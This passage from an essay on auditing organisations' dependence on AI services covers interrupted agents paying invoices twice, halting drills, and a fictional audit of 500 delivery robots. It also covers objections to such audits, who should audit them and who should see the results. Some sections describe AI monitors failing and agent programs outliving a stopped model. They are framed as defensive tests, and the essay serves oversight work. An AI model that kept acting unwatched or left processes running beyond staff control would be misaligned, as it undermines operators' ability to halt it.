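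The audit would need a separate test for agents, because a connection can fail halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is paying 400 invoices and loses its link to the model after sending the 250th payment but before recording it. When it resumes, it may pay that invoice again. If it has kept no record and starts over, it will pay the first 250 invoices twice. A unique reference number on each payment lets the bank reject duplicates, and many payment systems already handle interrupted requests this way.

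Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop its work. An agent may have started a program that copies files or deletes old records, and that program can keep running on another machine after the model has stopped. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of what an agent can leave running and how staff would end it. Temporary permissions limit the damage, because a program whose access expires after ten minutes can't keep copying or deleting files beyond that.

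These points add three items to the audit:

| Item | Question | Pass test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and logs | If they fail alone, does the model stop, continue with reduced powers or run unwatched? | Staff switch off the monitor during real work, and the model enters the planned state on time |
| Halting | Can staff stop the model while the usual login, network or cloud region is down? | They do so in a drill with each of the three missing |
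| Interrupted agents | What does an agent leave half-finished or still running? | After a cut at a random moment, staff find and end every leftover program, and no action happens twice |

OpenAI could switch off a monitor, time the response, and present the results as part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making structured safety documentation, covering technical safeguards and operational practices, a condition for continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs. The paper acknowledges that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The monitor test is one of the few parts of a safety case that they can already carry out much as power station operators test an emergency shutdown.

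### A fleet of 500 delivery robots

A fictional company runs 500 small robots that deliver meals, groceries and prescriptions on the pavements of one city. Each robot steers itself and carries SIM cards from two mobile carriers. The dispatch software runs in three zones of one cloud region. An agent built on a rented AI model reads notices of street closures and sends the robots new routes. Eight remote staff are on duty at any time, and five vans collect robots that get stuck.

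| Item | What the auditors find | Result | Cheapest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The list omits the firm that supplies the closure notices | Partial | Add the firm and ask for its own suppliers |
| Shared causes | The backup AI model runs in the same region as dispatch | Fail | Use the backup from another region |
| Loss of each item | A robot that loses its link for two minutes stops where it is | Fail | Let it finish the delivery and then park |
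| Human help | Eight staff are enough on a normal day but not in a blackout | Fail | Park most of the fleet when signals go dark |
| Restart | The instructions are stored in the region they would restart | Fail | Print them and keep a copy elsewhere |
| Harm to others | Stopped robots block crossings and narrow pavements | Fail | Forbid stops there unless the robot is damaged |
| Notice | Police reach a person in 20 seconds, but staff cannot send robots' positions | Partial | Prepare a map that staff can share |
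| Monitoring and logs | The routing agent keeps sending routes when its monitor fails | Fail | Freeze routes after five minutes without the monitor |
| Halting | A stop order reaches only robots with a connection | Partial | Add a stop button on the robot and a time limit for driving without a link |
| Interrupted agents | Robots ignore an incomplete route and keep the old one | Pass | None needed |

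The staffing result follows from the audit's formula. On a normal day, each robot asks for help once every ten hours and each answer takes two minutes, so the fleet needs 500 × 0.1 × 2 ÷ 60, or about 1.7 people. In a blackout, the pedestrian signals are dark. If each moving robot then asks for help three times an hour and each answer takes three minutes, the fleet needs 75 people. The eight on duty can answer 160 requests an hour, enough for about 53 moving robots. The other 447 would have to stop and wait.

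The company could never justify 67 extra people for a few bad hours a year. When many signals go dark, it could instead tell the robots to park themselves away from doors, kerb ramps and crossings, and keep only those carrying prescriptions moving. If 40 robots are carrying prescriptions, they send 120 requests an hour and keep six of the eight staff busy, leaving two to answer the police. Keeping 50 robots moving would need 7.5 people. The company has eight, but the queue would be long because almost nobody would be free.

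Where the robots stop matters as much as how many do. If a robot spends 4% of its time on road crossings, a fault that freezes the whole fleet leaves about 20 in the road. Finishing a crossing takes a few seconds and needs no network, so the company's first fix from the table should be to make robots do this before they stop. Robots that stop elsewhere can still trap people. A wheelchair user who meets one on a narrow pavement may have to turn back or go into the road.

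Each van collects four robots an hour, so the five vans need 25 hours to clear the whole fleet. If 90% of the robots can drive home later on their stored maps, the vans have only 50 to collect and finish in two and a half hours. In the first hours after a stoppage, the robots' ability to move on their own therefore helps far more than a sixth van, which would only cut the 25 hours to about 21.

The table also shows that a few cheap changes can achieve a lot. Most of the fixes are software settings, printed pages or contract changes. None of them removes the fleet's dependence on one city's electricity, which the company can't do much about, but the company can make sure that its robots end up parked beside a wall in a blackout.

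### Objections to the audit

An operator needs a map of its dependencies to protect its weak points, but the map can also help attackers. That risk is a good reason not to publish the map, and it is suppliers' best reason for keeping theirs private. The risk is greatest when maps are collected, because a regulator's database of 5,000 maps would show an attacker which few buildings many companies depend on. Regulators can collect the names of suppliers, which they need to see where many operators depend on the same one, and leave exact addresses and routes on the operators' premises for inspectors to read there.

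An audit can cost a company more than it saves for years. If four people audit the robot company for six weeks at $4,000 a week each, the audit costs $96,000. The fleet makes 12 deliveries per robot per day at $5 each, and a lost day costs $30,000 in revenue. With one two-day stoppage every three years, the company loses an average of $20,000 a year, so it would take almost five years to recover the cost of the audit even if the audit prevented every stoppage. A rational owner might skip it, because these figures leave out the harm to other people, such as late medicines, blocked pavements and the time police officers spend on the phone. Harm to others is the usual reason for making a safety check compulsory. Regulators can also use it to decide how much auditing to require, since a recipe chatbot whose failure hurts nobody needs only a page of notes.

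Some auditors will find a shared dependency that nobody can remove, because there are few independent suppliers. A city has one grid, most countries have three or four mobile networks, and only a handful of companies develop the strongest AI models. Huertas and Schmidt concede that it is hard to find genuine substitutes for the providers on DORA's list. An audit still helps, since a hospital that knows both its AI assistants will fail together can train its night shift to use paper forms. Audits may also do some harm. If auditors tell 200 companies with the same main provider to sign up with the same backup, that backup becomes another shared point of failure, and it may not have capacity for all of them when the main provider fails. Only someone who sees the results of many audits can notice this.

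The inventory goes out of date quickly, because AI companies change models and data centres faster than most companies do. Operators can update part of it automatically and repeat the rest after certain events, such as a new cloud region, a new supplier or wider permissions for an agent. Tests of how a system behaves when a dependency fails stay useful for longer. A robot that parks safely after losing its network link will do so whichever carrier has failed, even if nobody had listed the cause. Auditors with a limited budget should therefore spend more on drills than on the inventory.

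The objection with the most evidence behind it is that dependency audits can become box-ticking. A supplier register could pass the European trial's checks with a supplier missing, and AI bills of materials earn points for fields even when their contents are wrong. Huertas and Schmidt advise financial firms to test their backup designs "beyond paper architecture", which suggests that some designs exist mostly on paper. Drills can also become a formality if the operator chooses a quiet day and warns everyone beforehand.

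Several measures can partly improve the reliability of a failure drill. The auditor can choose the date and pick the failed item at random from the inventory that morning. Operators can write down their predictions first, so that they can't later claim to have expected a surprising result. A regulator can compare audits with what happens in real outages. If a company passed its drill in May but its staff couldn't log in to halt a model in September, the regulator has reason to question the auditor as well as the company. None of these measures works if the auditor wants to avoid trouble.

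### Who should audit, and who should see the results

An operator's own engineers know the system best and cost the least, but they share the operator's assumptions and report to its managers. An outside firm is more likely to question those assumptions, but it has a reason to go easy on the operator because it wants to keep the contract. Regulators can demand documents but have few people who can read a cluster configuration. A combination is probably best for most operators, with internal staff keeping the inventory up to date, an outside team choosing and observing the drills, and the regulator repeating a few of them without notice.

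Some AI developers already let outside assessors in. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that test or study AI models, would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The arrangement includes declarations of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, a way to settle disputes and rules on publication, but OpenAI chose the assessors itself. They are well suited to the monitoring and halting items, but checking a diesel generator or a shared cable duct takes other skills, so a full dependency audit would also need a power engineer and a network engineer.

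Large suppliers can't host every customer's auditors. If 1,000 banks each took up five days of a cloud provider's staff time a year, the total would be 5,000 working days, or about 23 full-time people. Huertas and Schmidt expect DORA's oversight to encourage pooled checks, in which many customers rely on one examination. This is much cheaper and lets the customers hire better auditors. But a mistake by one team then misleads all 1,000 banks, so each bank still has to test what happens to its own services when the provider becomes unavailable. DORA keeps that responsibility with the bank even if the supplier is under direct supervision.

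The results contain different things for different readers:

| Reader | What they should get | What the operator can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | All findings and drill records, with maps to inspect on site | Nothing |
| Business customers | Which items the service shares with its backup, and how long reduced service lasts | Addresses, cable routes, prices |
| Fire, police and ambulance services | How machines behave when they stop, how to move them, how many staff answer calls | Software details |
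| Local government | The largest number of machines that could stop at once, and the time needed to clear them | Names of suppliers |
| Public | Date, scope, pass or fail for each item, and overdue repairs | Details of open weaknesses |

Emergency services should be among the first to see the audit findings because they bear the consequences of failures and have no contract through which to request them. If a fire chief had seen findings like the robot company's on harm to others and notice before the San Francisco blackout, the chief would have had a better idea of what to expect from the cars. A grid operator also needs to know how a data centre reacts to a voltage dip, and NERC has already asked grid companies, in its alert, to collect such data.

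Publishing audit failures gives companies a reason to commission a lenient audit, or none, because each weakness could bring a headline or a fine. Aviation reduced this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Regulators of AI systems could similarly allow a fixed period for repairs, such as 90 days, during which a finding stays confidential unless it puts people in immediate danger. If companies missed the deadline, the public would see that the repair was overdue. Companies would then face consequences for leaving known weaknesses in place, and would have no reason to avoid finding them.
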